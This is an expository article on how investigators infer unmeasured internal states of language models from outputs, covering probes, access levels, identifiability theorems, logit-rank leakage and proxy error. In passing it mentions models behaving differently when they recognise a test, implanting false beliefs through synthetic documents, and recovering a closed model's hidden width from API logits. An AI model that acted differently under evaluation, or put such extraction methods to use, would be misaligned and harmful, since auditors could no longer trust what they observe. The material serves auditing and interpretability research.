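# Inferring unmeasured internal states of AI models from observable outputs

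## Internal states, outputs and bounds

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, one piece at a time. In between, it performs a very long calculation on lists of numbers, which users and most investigators do not see. Many questions about a model are about this calculation, such as whether it encoded the answer to a question the model got wrong, whether it determined the conclusion before the model wrote out its reasons, or whether it represented the question as coming from a test. These properties are called internal states. The output does not show them directly, so investigators usually measure something they can observe, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly, as a proxy for the state. They then need to find out how wrong the proxy can be, and in which direction.

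### The parts of a language model

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, use the prompt "New Orleans is in" as an example. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so that the vector for "in" can take up information from "New" and "Orleans". A small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds its results to the incoming vector and does not overwrite it. In the notation of *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of models that encode the direction of cause and effect but fail to express it in yes/no answers, layer number $\ell$ computes

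$$u^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = u^{(\ell)} + \text{MLP}(u^{(\ell)}),$$

where $h$ stands for the vectors and MLP for the small network. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. The model computes them afresh for every text, whereas its weights, the numbers that determine what each layer does, stay fixed once training ends.

Everything that bears on the next token has to reach the last layer's vector at the last token. A final step turns that vector into one raw score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

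$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}.$$

For "New Orleans is in", a competent model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a tiny one. The difference between two tokens' logits, the logit margin, equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a margin of 2 for "Yes" over "No" makes "Yes" about 7.4 times as likely. The program then samples a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation. A visible answer is therefore one sample from a distribution, and a model that gives "Yes" a probability of 55 per cent will often print the same word as one that gives it 99 per cent.

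Many models write out reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought counts as output because it consists of sampled tokens, like any other text the model generates, but it also becomes input as the model continues. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) arranges four stages in sequence: training data, activations, probabilities and printed output. The paper uses this sequence to sort evidence and does not claim to have validated it as a causal pathway.

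### Who can see what

How much of this an investigator can reach depends on the access level.

| Access level | What the investigator can see |
|---|---|
| Text only | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought |
| Token probabilities | The above, and the logits or probabilities behind each token |
| Activations and weights | Every intermediate vector, with the means to alter it |

These levels are usually called black-box, grey-box and white-box, terms taken from software testing. Authors agree on what black-box and white-box mean but define grey-box differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses it for any limited access to a model's inner workings, which can include sampling probabilities and some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the access of a company that deploys someone else's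 model and holds the logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but nothing from inside the model. An audit that reports "grey-box access" may therefore not have examined any activations.

Outside evaluators often get only text. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) attributes this partly to security risks. An evaluator who receives token probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and architecture, and one who receives activations and gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) may be able to recover some of the weights. Safeguards against such leaks take staff time, which companies may not have. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could lower most of these risks, for instance by letting evaluators run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay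 on the company's servers. Evaluators are also short of time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. A regulator who arrives after an incident normally has only black-box access and needs the developer's cooperation to get more. Anyone can read the activations of an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights, so researchers run many of the experiments in this field on such models.

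Text outputs alone are still useful. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields evidence about the actual system, permits repeated queries at little cost and works the same way on every model. The paper also holds that the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this guarantee does not hold if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

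Researchers with access to a model's activations can use probes and steering. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds on new examples, and controls rule out that it merely learned the task by itself, then the activations carry information about the property. In steering, researchers add a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes using both techniques as a stricter test than using either alone, because a direction in the activations can encode a variable without controlling what the model does.

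### Estimates and bounds

Suppose a hotel guest hears three different voices through the wall. If none of them comes from a television, at least three people are next door, so three is a lower bound. The bound may be very loose, because the guest would still count three voices if nine more people were silent, but it cannot be too high while the assumption holds. If the television is on, the bound is no longer guaranteed. The guest might also assume that half the people in any room are keeping quiet, and estimate that there are six. That estimate could be close on average over many rooms and still be too high or too low tonight.

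Let $S$ be the hidden quantity and $P$ the proxy. $P$ is a good estimate if $P - S$ averages near zero. It is a lower bound if $P \le S$ in every case that meets the stated assumptions, and an upper bound if $P \ge S$ in all of them. Establishing a lower bound requires a reason why $P$ cannot exceed $S$ under those assumptions, not just a long record of $P$ falling below $S$.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) has an example in which the same formula gives a bound in one place and fails to give one in another. The model had to name a value out of roughly 50 candidates, and its choice among them was right 25.5 per cent of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, converts an accuracy $a$ over $N$ equally likely candidates into a minimum amount of information:

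$$I \ge \ln N - H(a) - (1-a)\ln(N-1), \qquad H(a) = -a\ln a - (1-a)\ln(1-a).$$

With these numbers, the model's output must have drawn on at least about 0.45 nats of information about the correct value, out of a possible 3.9 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On trials where the model answered wrongly, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, which the formula converts to 2.32 nats. But the formula depends on how uncertain the correct value was to begin with, and selecting only the wrong trials may change that. The study therefore treats 2.32 nats as an interpretable proxy, not a formal bound.

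### Three meanings of "the model knows X"

The probe in that experiment found the right value on trials where the model's printed answer was wrong. Whether the model "knew" the value on those trials depends on what "knew" means, so researchers need to define the term before they can bound what a model knows.

Under one definition, a model knows X if an investigator can decode X from its activations. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this to the old philosophical idea that smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. Its main example is a model that had learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, without ever receiving the board. Probes recovered the state of the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Ye and colleagues used a probe to test for factual knowledge in the activations of the OLMo 2 models, whose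 training text is public. On facts about things that the text mentions exactly once, the probe scored 84 per cent, while the models expressed the facts only 54 per cent of the time. This gap narrowed in larger models. Probe scores and question-answering scores are on different scales, so the 30-point difference does not measure the amount of hidden knowledge, but it does suggest that the models have some knowledge they do not express.

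A more demanding definition requires the model to use X in producing its output. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained tiny two-layer models on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), where the right closing bracket depends on the most recent bracket still open. They could read from the trained models how deep the nesting was, how far apart matching brackets were, and which open bracket needed closing. They then interfered with each of these signals. Removing the directions that encoded depth, or a few of those that encoded distance, hardly affected accuracy, although removing the same number of random directions lowered it substantially. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.014 for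 a randomly chosen link. The results were similar in a model of the same size that had learned subject–verb agreement in simple English sentences.

The bracket models meet the decoding definition of knowing the current nesting depth, but apparently not the use definition. The second result is less clear than the figures suggest, because further interventions by Sharma and colleagues indicate that depth and distance help determine where attention goes. It is therefore safer to call this information "unnecessary" than "unused". Whether larger models show the same split is untested.

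A model can also use information that a probe decodes poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the vectors for the parts of the picture containing the objects influenced the model's count, but a probe could decode the count from them only weakly. In the final layers, a probe could decode the count accurately from vectors that no longer influenced it. How well a probe decodes information therefore sets neither an upper nor a lower bound on how much the model uses it.

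Behavioural definitions leave the activations out of it. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a formula from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, on which a model believes P if, when someone asks it directly, it consistently outputs P or text that agrees with P. Direct questions are a narrow slice of behaviour, and a stronger version requires the model to act as if X were true across many settings, including tasks that never mention X. (Some work on factual recall uses another variant, which counts how often a model scores correct answers above wrong ones.)

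### A case on which the definitions disagree

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, accept false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. One method was to assert the claim in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, using the most convincing of 20 versions. Another was to train the model further on 40,000 invented documents that took the claim for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

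They first gave the models tasks that involved the fact only indirectly. In the cake case, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models with the false fact in their prompt mostly relied on it, except when it was absurd. A standard truth probe, trained on 200 true and false general-knowledge items, gave a matching result. In most categories, it classified the false statement as true and the correct one as false.

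Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling them to reason from first principles, asking them to find the error in a passage that stated the false fact, and having a second model argue with them over four turns. The prompted models often gave up the false fact. The team also trained an adversarial probe on a smaller Llama model to find any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from truths, and the probe distinguished the two.

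The evidence conflicts on whether a prompted model knows that cakes bake at 350°F. Its work on ordinary tasks and the standard probe suggest that it doesn't, but its answers under challenge suggest that it does. The adversarial probe shows that the activations keep the implanted claim distinct from true ones, though Slocum and colleagues warn that such a difference need not amount to disbelief. In the models trained on documents, the probe seems to have partly detected the documents' surprised tone. Because a probe only reads activations, neither result shows which signal drives the output.

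Training on documents had a deeper effect than prompting, and even the adversarial probe did not detect the most plausible false facts. But the model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, then identified it as false when asked to criticise a text asserting it. The behavioural definition alone therefore gives two answers to whether the model accepts the law. Judging by the physics problems will overstate the model's acceptance if the model must still accept the law when asked to criticise it, but will be about right if the model only has to use the law in calculations.

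### Belief as behaviour and belief as representation

Philosophers have a similar, older dispute about people. In one tradition, believing something means fitting a pattern of behaviour. Decision theorists reconstruct a person's beliefs from her preferences among bets. Donald Davidson and David Lewis interpreted what people say and do on the charitable assumption that they are mostly right or at least reasonable. These approaches don't require finding the belief inside the head, and people explained one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires long before they could look there.

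Herrmann and Levinstein grant that many accounts of belief need no internal representation, but they look for one in language models because the evidence available differs from the evidence about people. An experimenter can pay a person to report her beliefs honestly. Under the Brier rule, someone who states a probability $x$ receives $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the claim is true and $1-x^2$ if it is false, so she expects to earn the most by stating what she really thinks. A language model cannot receive the money, and it is unclear that it has preferences at all, but an investigator with full access can read and alter every number in it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what an internal representation must be like to count as a belief, and they propose four criteria, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

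The representation should be *accurate* on questions where the model ought to know the answer. But a probe can easily be accurate on some questions without detecting truth in general. Probes from earlier work by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80 per cent on common facts, but fell to between 40 and 60 per cent when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

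It should also be *coherent*: it should classify rephrasings of a claim the same way, and a claim and its denial in opposite ways. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) measured this in 16 models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They paired a harmful statement with an opposing safe one, appended "Yes" or "No" to each, and used a probe to score all four versions between 0 and 1. Their contradiction index is the product of the two "Yes" scores plus the product of the two "No" scores. If "Yes" scores 0.85 on one statement and 0.88 on its opposite, and "No" scores the remainder each time, the index is 0.77. With more coherent "Yes" scores of 0.92 and 0.14, it is 0.20. A low index is still weak evidence of belief, because other properties are just as coherent as truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention "most Westerners believe this" as an example.

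*Uniformity* requires the same decoding to work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein present this as a pragmatic demand, because a representation that changes with the topic is of little help to anyone trying to read it. They concede that the early evidence goes somewhat against uniformity, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Finally, *use* requires the model to rely on the representation when producing its answers, so switching "true" to "false" in the representation should make those answers worse. If no representation meets the four criteria reasonably well, Herrmann and Levinstein would rather stop speaking of belief in language models.

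Researchers use different criteria for identifying representations. Harding (2023) requires that activations carry information, that the model use them for its task, and that they be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation requirement and objects to tying a representation to one task, because the representation would then explain less.

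*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that the search for internal states should start from behavior. A probe can only find what its labels describe, and researchers choose the labels. In the Othello model, labelling squares as "black" or "white" gives very different results from labelling them as "mine" or "yours". A probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, since the two labels would match on almost any usable set of sentences.

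Friedman and Duede's main objection concerns acceptance, a state that the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. A barrister may treat her client's innocence as settled for the length of a trial without believing in it. Acceptance guides action, is fairly coherent and can occur in many domains, so it could pass most of the tests for belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by changing the circumstances: belief responds to evidence but not to changes in the stakes, while acceptance shifts with practical needs. For a language model, this means varying its training, instructions, prompts, available tools and conversation history, and observing what it does. Friedman and Duede borrow a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers had mapped how weakly electric fish respond to signals spread across the whole body, but they had to watch the fish hunt to learn that those signals were mostly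 communication and that prey produced narrow ones. When they tested narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that nobody had known to look for.

The experiment with implanted facts supports Friedman and Duede to a fair degree. Arguing with the prompted models revealed that they held the false facts only shallowly, which the standard truth probe did not detect. Friedman and Duede would keep using interpretability, but not as the only basis for deciding what a representation means. Behaviour is not enough on its own either. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a system that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two will produce different text. Someone who has only the text, and does not know which kind of system produced it, cannot infer the belief from it.

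## What outputs can determine in principle

Collecting more output does not always reveal what produced it. Suppose every customer in a café buys one coffee and one cake and pays £7. Someone who sees only the totals can tell that the two prices add up to £7, but more totals won't reveal either price. Each price must be between £0 and £7, and the total for one customer who bought only a coffee would reveal both. Statisticians call a hidden quantity identifiable if its different values always produce different distributions of observable data, so that unlimited data would determine its value. If the data only narrow it to a range, as with the price of the coffee, they call it set identifiable.

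The most complete output data for a language model would be the exact probability of every token after every possible prompt. Even that data would not determine some of the model's internal properties.

### When outputs match exactly

Most language models compute the probability of the next token from dot products between two sets of vectors. Let $f(x)$ be the last layer's vector after the text $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the unembedding of token $y$, a fixed vector that the model stores for that token. The logit for $y$ is the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, and the model computes the probability $p(y\mid x)$ of token $y$ after text $x$ from the logits alone. Doubling the first entry of every $f(x)$ and halving the first entry of every $g(y)$ would therefore leave every output unchanged. More generally, the outputs stay the same if one multiplies every $f(x)$ by an invertible matrix $A$ and every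 $g(y)$ by the inverse of $A$'s transpose.

By the linear identifiability theorem, if two models of this form give every token exactly the same probability after every text, their text vectors differ only by an invertible linear transformation. That is, $f(x) = A f'(x)$ for some invertible matrix $A$, where $f(x)$ and $f'(x)$ are the two models' vectors for text $x$. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) restates the theorem from earlier work.

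The theorem requires a diversity condition. If the vectors have $M$ entries, there must be $M$ texts whose vectors, measured from that of a reference text, point in $M$ independent directions, and the same must hold for $M$ tokens and a reference token. Otherwise the text vectors could vary in a direction that never affects the output, and nobody could detect that variation from outside. Language models easily meet the condition for tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, far more than the number of entries in its vectors.

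Under these assumptions, the outputs determine whether a linear probe can decode a property from the last layer, because the matrix $A$ converts any probe that works on $f'$ into an equivalent probe on $f$. The outputs do not determine which entry of the vector encodes the property. They also do not determine how close the vectors for two texts are, since $A$ can stretch some directions and shrink others.

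The theorem covers only the last layer. Because each layer adds its results to the incoming vector, layer 10 of a network could add a vector that encodes "this is a test", and layer 20 could subtract it. If the layers in between ignored it, the outputs would match those of a network that never encoded the property, but a probe on layer 15 would distinguish the two networks. Nielsen and colleagues note that finding conditions under which outputs identify the earlier layers is an open problem. Those layers may contain most of the internal states that interest investigators, such as a conclusion the model reaches before it writes anything.

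### When outputs nearly match

Two separately trained models never have exactly equal outputs. Researchers often measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one text is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)},$$

and which they then average over texts. It is zero when the two distributions are the same. One might expect a tiny divergence to imply nearly equivalent representations, but Nielsen and colleagues prove that it doesn't. They construct pairs of models whose divergence shrinks towards zero while their representations stay as different as before.

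A simplified version of the construction fits in two dimensions. Imagine a classifier that sorts pictures into cats, dogs, cars and buses. In model A, the four label vectors point in four directions at right angles, and each picture's vector has length 1 and points the same way as its label. Model B swaps the directions of "dog" and "car" and moves the pictures of dogs and cars along with them. With label vectors of length 3, a picture of a cat gives these probabilities:

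| Label | Direction in A | Probability in A | Direction in B | Probability in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0° | 0.907 | 0° | 0.907 |
| dog | 90° | 0.045 | 180° | 0.002 |
| car | 180° | 0.002 | 90° | 0.045 |
| bus | 270° | 0.045 | 270° | 0.045 |

Models A and B agree on the answer and disagree only about the unlikely alternatives. The KL divergence between their outputs is 0.13 nats, and lengthening the label vectors to 10, without changing the picture vectors, reduces it to about 0.0005. The vectors for cats and cars are opposite in A but at right angles in B. A linear map always sends opposite vectors to opposite vectors, so no linear map can turn A's representation into B's. In a simulation by Nielsen and colleagues, lengthening the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the representations, which is 1 when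 they are linearly equivalent, never rose above 0.001.

The KL divergence misses the difference because it weights each disagreement by the token's probability. In the example, the models' log-probabilities for "dog" differ by 3 at the shorter length and by 10 at the longer one, so by that measure they move apart. Nielsen and colleagues therefore define a distance on log-probabilities. Its main component compares how the log-probability of a token $y$ varies across texts in the two models:

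$$t(y)=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}_x\!\left[\frac{\ln p(y\mid x)}{\psi(y)}-\frac{\ln p'(y\mid x)}{\psi'(y)}\right]}.$$

Here $\psi(y)$ is a scale factor, the standard deviation across texts of the difference between $\ln p(y\mid x)$ and the log-probability of a reference token. The full distance is the largest of these values and of similar ones that compare tokens within a text, along with some small terms for differences in scale. If this distance is at most $\epsilon$ and a slightly stronger diversity condition holds, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most $2M\epsilon$, on a scale where 0 means linearly equivalent and 1 is the maximum.

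This is an upper bound on an internal difference, computed from outputs alone, but it is hard to use. It rules nothing out unless $\epsilon$ is below $1/(2M)$, which is 0.25 for vectors with two entries and about 0.00012 for vectors with 4,096. It also requires accurate log-probabilities for very unlikely tokens. An investigator who can only sample text would need around a million samples to see a one-in-a-million token once.

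Nielsen and colleagues also trained image classifiers with two-dimensional representations on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Two separately trained models of the same design reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but arranged the classes differently. One placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and the other between automobiles and horses. The canonical correlation between their representations was 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply similar representations. However, the two models' outputs were not nearly equal. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, and their log-probabilities were too far apart for the bound to apply.

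Disagreement may be smaller in larger models. When Nielsen and colleagues trained small networks of increasing width on artificial data, the wider networks were more similar to one another in both outputs and representations. So many mathematically possible arrangements may not arise in training, but an investigator who relies on that is making an empirical assumption.

### Reconstructing a state over time

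Control engineers have related concepts for systems that change over time. They call a system observable if its outputs determine its initial state, and reconstructible if they determine its current state. For example, if a car's state consists of its position and speed, a record of its positions makes it observable, because the speed can be calculated from them. A speedometer record is not enough, because it gives the distance travelled but not the starting position.

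*Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) applies these definitions to a language model by treating its context window as the state. The window holds the last $c$ tokens, and at each step the model drops the oldest token and appends a new one. After $c$ steps, the window contains only tokens the model has output, so anyone who has read the output knows the state. If the original prompt was also visible, the reader knows the state from the start.

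This result is weaker than it sounds, because "state" here means the text in the model's context window. Recomputing the activations from that text also requires the model's weights, which a user of a closed model does not have.

The result also fails if part of the prompt stays hidden, as a company's system prompt often does. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues put a hidden element in front of ordinary sentences and had GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B write up to 100 tokens, always choosing the most probable one. In one version the hidden element was a single token, and they tried 100 different ones. In another it was the average of ten random token vectors, which matches no actual word. In a third, the model had a hidden memory that blended its top candidates from the previous step, and the observer didn't know how many candidates were blended. The researchers looked for the largest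 group of hidden trajectories that produced the same text.

| Hidden element | Largest group, GPT-2 | Largest group, LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 35% | 20% |
| Average of ten token vectors | 70% | 15% |
| Memory of the previous step | 80% | 30% |

These percentages probably overstate the problem for real system prompts, since a page of instructions usually changes what a model writes much more than a single stray token does. They also depend on the access level. A hidden token can shift the probabilities without changing which token is most likely, so an observer who sees token probabilities could presumably distinguish more of the trajectories.

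How much the outputs reveal also depends on the prompt. When Liu and colleagues optimised the visible prompt to make GPT-2's outputs diverge, the largest group of hidden tokens with indistinguishable outputs fell to 1 per cent of 1,000, or about 10 tokens, so the outputs still did not always identify the hidden token.

The experiment gives a lower bound on the number of different hidden texts. If a model always picks the most probable token, the same visible and hidden text must lead to the same output, so five different outputs to one visible prompt require at least five different hidden texts. Seeing the same output five times does not show that there was only one hidden text, because different hidden texts can lead to the same output.

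### A lower bound on hidden width

The same kind of reasoning gives an exact bound on a model's hidden width, the number of entries in its last-layer vector. Write the unembeddings as the rows of a matrix $W$, with one row per token and $d$ columns. A last-layer vector $h$ then produces the logits $\ell = Wh$. If an investigator collects logits from $n$ prompts and places them side by side, they form the matrix

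$$L = [\,\ell_1\;\cdots\;\ell_n\,] = W\,[\,h_1\;\cdots\;h_n\,], \qquad\text{so}\qquad \operatorname{rank}(L)\le d.$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, and multiplying by $W$ cannot increase that number. The rank of the observed logits is therefore a lower bound on $d$.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a hidden width of 1, with $W = (2, 1, -1)^\top$. If $h = 1$, the logits are $(2, 1, -1)$, and if $h = 3$, they are $(6, 3, -3)$. Every output is a multiple of $W$. An investigator who instead observes $(2, 1, -1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$, which are not multiples of each other, can conclude that the hidden width is at least 2 without knowing $W$.

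Companies that share numerical outputs usually share log-probabilities rather than logits. For each prompt, the two differ by a constant. Subtracting the prompt's average log-probability removes this constant. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the resulting vectors also span at most $d$ dimensions.

With only 100 prompts, the rank cannot exceed 100, so the bound may be very loose. If the rank stops rising as the investigator adds prompts, the value it reaches is a good estimate of $d$. It equals $d$ only if the prompts are varied enough and $W$ has no redundant columns. Finlayson and colleagues found that the singular values, which measure how much each further dimension contributes, dropped sharply at the correct number for models whose width was public. A similar drop led them to estimate a width of 4,096 for OpenAI's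 gpt-3.5-turbo.

Measurement noise can break the guarantee that the rank is at most $d$. Rounding errors point in random directions, so counting every nonzero direction gives a rank above $d$. The investigator then has to decide which directions are too small to count, which turns the exact bound into an estimate.

The bound depends on the output step for a single token, but outputs over longer stretches of text also have an approximately low-rank structure. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices of logits with a row for each of up to 10,000 opening texts and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. Matrices of much lower rank approximated them well, which the single-token bound does not explain. This structure was absent at the start of training and emerged early.

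*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) considers the case where such a matrix has rank at most $d$, exactly rather than approximately, for every length of opening text. A simple recurrent model, which keeps $d$ numbers in memory and updates them with a linear rule for each token it reads, could then reproduce the language model's outputs perfectly. Someone with access only to outputs could not tell whether they came from this recurrent model or from a network with dozens of attention layers. The rank would determine how much memory is needed to produce the outputs, but not what the language model stores or how it computes with it. Real models have low rank only approximately, so the equivalence is approximate too.

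### What processing can and cannot do to information

The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, sets a more general limit. Let $S$ be a hidden property, $A$ the activations and $O$ the output. If $O$ depends on $S$ only through $A$, then

$$I(S;O)\le I(S;A),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Computing an output from the activations can lose information about $S$ but cannot add any. The minimum of 0.45 nats that *Attention Deficits in Language Models* derived from a model's answers is therefore also a minimum for the activations behind those answers.

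The condition holds only if $A$ includes everything through which the property can influence the output. For a single next token, the last layer's final vector is enough, but one vector from a middle layer is not, because attention in later layers can bring in information from other tokens. An output can therefore contain more information about a property than the vector an investigator probed.

The inequality also does not limit how easily a reader can extract the information. Suppose two entries of a vector record whether each of two switches is on, and $S$ is whether exactly one of them is on. The entries determine $S$ completely, but no linear probe can classify all four combinations correctly. If a later layer reduces the entries to a single number that is 1 when exactly one switch is on and 0 otherwise, a linear probe on that number can always identify $S$. The later layer contains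 less information, because it no longer records which switch is on, but a linear probe can extract more about $S$ from it. Researchers call the information a given reader can extract "usable information", and processing can increase it.

A failed probe does not show that the activations lack a property, and an output-based method that beats a probe does not show that the outputs contain more information than the activations.

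### How well outputs predict activations

These theorems leave a wide range between what outputs must reveal and what they could reveal under good conditions. A few experiments on open-weight models have measured how much outputs reveal in practice.

Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, used two tasks from psychology to study how eight models organise the meanings of 5,000 common English nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model was given a noun with 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, each noun appeared with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model was given a noun alone and wrote five associated words, repeating this 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they drew similar responses. The team then compared these similarities with how closely the nouns' activation vectors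 pointed in the same direction, measured by cosine similarity.

The correlation averaged 0.43 for forced choice and 0.18 for free association across models, layers and ways of presenting the nouns. According to Schiekiera and colleagues, the gap arises because forced choice tests every noun against the same vocabulary, while free associations are spread over so many words that two related nouns may share almost no responses.

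A correlation of 0.43 accounts for only about 18 per cent of the variation. On average, forced choice recovered one of the five nouns closest to a given noun in the activations. The correlation also depends on how one measures the activations. It was 0.46 when the noun appeared in the instructions for either task but 0.35 when the team averaged the noun's activations over 50 natural sentences. Even perfect knowledge of a model's outputs would not determine the cosine similarities in its last layer, because linear maps can change those similarities while leaving the outputs unchanged.

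Schiekiera and colleagues found that the best predictor of how similar two nouns were in a model's activations was their average similarity in the other seven models' activations, rather than the model's own behaviour. The correlation was 0.74, which fits the idea that training pushes models towards similar representations. For held-out nouns, adding forced-choice data to predictions based on other models and standard word vectors raised the share of variance explained by 0.022, while free-association data added 0.002. Forced choice therefore provides some information specific to the model, but most of what can be predicted about how it represents common nouns is shared with other models. The results come from frequent English nouns, and they don't show whether the predicted similarity for a particular pair of words is too high or too low.

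Statistics of the output distribution provide weaker evidence. *How Much Internal Structure Leaks Through a Language Model's Outputs?* is an unreviewed LessWrong post that the site automatically rejected under its rule against text written with language models. It reports an experiment with GPT-2 on 100 short texts, which used three summaries of the output, such as how uncertain the model was about the next token, to predict the direction in which the activations varied most. The rank correlation rose from 0.36 at the input to 0.65 near the output. Later layers are plausibly easier to predict, since the model computes its output from them. But the experiment tested only one direction out of hundreds, so it does not support the post's claim that about 40 per cent of the internal structure is recoverable.

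Investigators can also learn more about a model by asking it follow-up questions. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) had a model answer a question, then asked it roughly 50 yes/no questions, such as whether it could explain its answer, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each. A linear classifier used these probabilities, in place of the model's activations, to predict whether the original answer was correct. They compared this classifier with a linear probe on the model's hidden state, scoring both by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one (0.5 is guessing).

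For LLaMA3-8B on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions people typed into Google, the follow-up answers scored 0.95 and the probe 0.65. On DHate, a test of recognising hateful text, the follow-up answers scored 0.86 and the probe 0.98. Neither method's score is a bound on the other's. The follow-up answers' advantage on factual questions also shrank in OpenAI models. For GPT-3.5 they scored 0.68, slightly below a simpler method that samples several answers and checks whether they agree in meaning.

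The result on Natural Questions is consistent with the data-processing inequality. Each follow-up question makes the model run again on a longer text that includes its own answer, so the replies depend on more than the vector that the probe reads. A linear probe on thousands of numbers can also fit chance patterns in its training examples, which is less of a risk for a classifier that uses about 50 numbers. Sam and colleagues found that the model's responses to unrelated sentences also helped predict whether it had been right, though generally less well. The classifier's success is therefore not evidence that the model's "yes" to a question about itself is true.

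## Finding the direction of a proxy's error

A proxy can track a hidden state closely and still overstate or understate how often the state occurs. Suppose a model sometimes infers from a conversation that the user is British, and an investigator wants to know how often. She can't see the inference, so she counts the conversations in which the model uses British spelling. Her count misses conversations in which the model made the inference but wrote "color". It also includes conversations in which the model used British spelling for another reason, such as copying it from a document. The misses lower the count and the false alarms raise it, so the direction of the error depends on which are more common.

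### When the reported rate is a bound

Let $p$ be the share of conversations in which the model makes the inference. The proxy's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of those conversations that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of the remaining conversations that it leaves unflagged. The reported rate $q$ combines correct flags and false alarms:

$$q = Se\cdot p + (1-Sp)(1-p).$$

Subtracting $p$ from both sides gives the error:

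$$q-p = (1-Sp)(1-p) - (1-Se)\,p.$$

The first term is the rate of false alarms and the second is the rate of missed cases. If $Sp = 1$, there are no false alarms, so $q$ never exceeds $p$ and is a lower bound. If $Se = 1$, there are no missed cases, so $q$ never falls below $p$ and is an upper bound. A proxy that makes both kinds of error is neither. The two terms are equal, and the error changes sign, at

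$$p^* = \frac{1-Sp}{(1-Se)+(1-Sp)}.$$

Suppose the spelling proxy has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.95. In 1,000 conversations, it would on average give these results:

| Conversations with the inference | Correct flags | Missed cases | False alarms | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 12 | 8 | 49 | 6.1% |
| 111 (11.1%) | 67 | 44 | 44 | 11.1% |
| 500 (50%) | 300 | 200 | 25 | 32.5% |

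The same proxy triples the rate when the inference is rare and understates it by about a third when the inference is common. (If an investigator pools both kinds of conversation, the two errors can cancel.)

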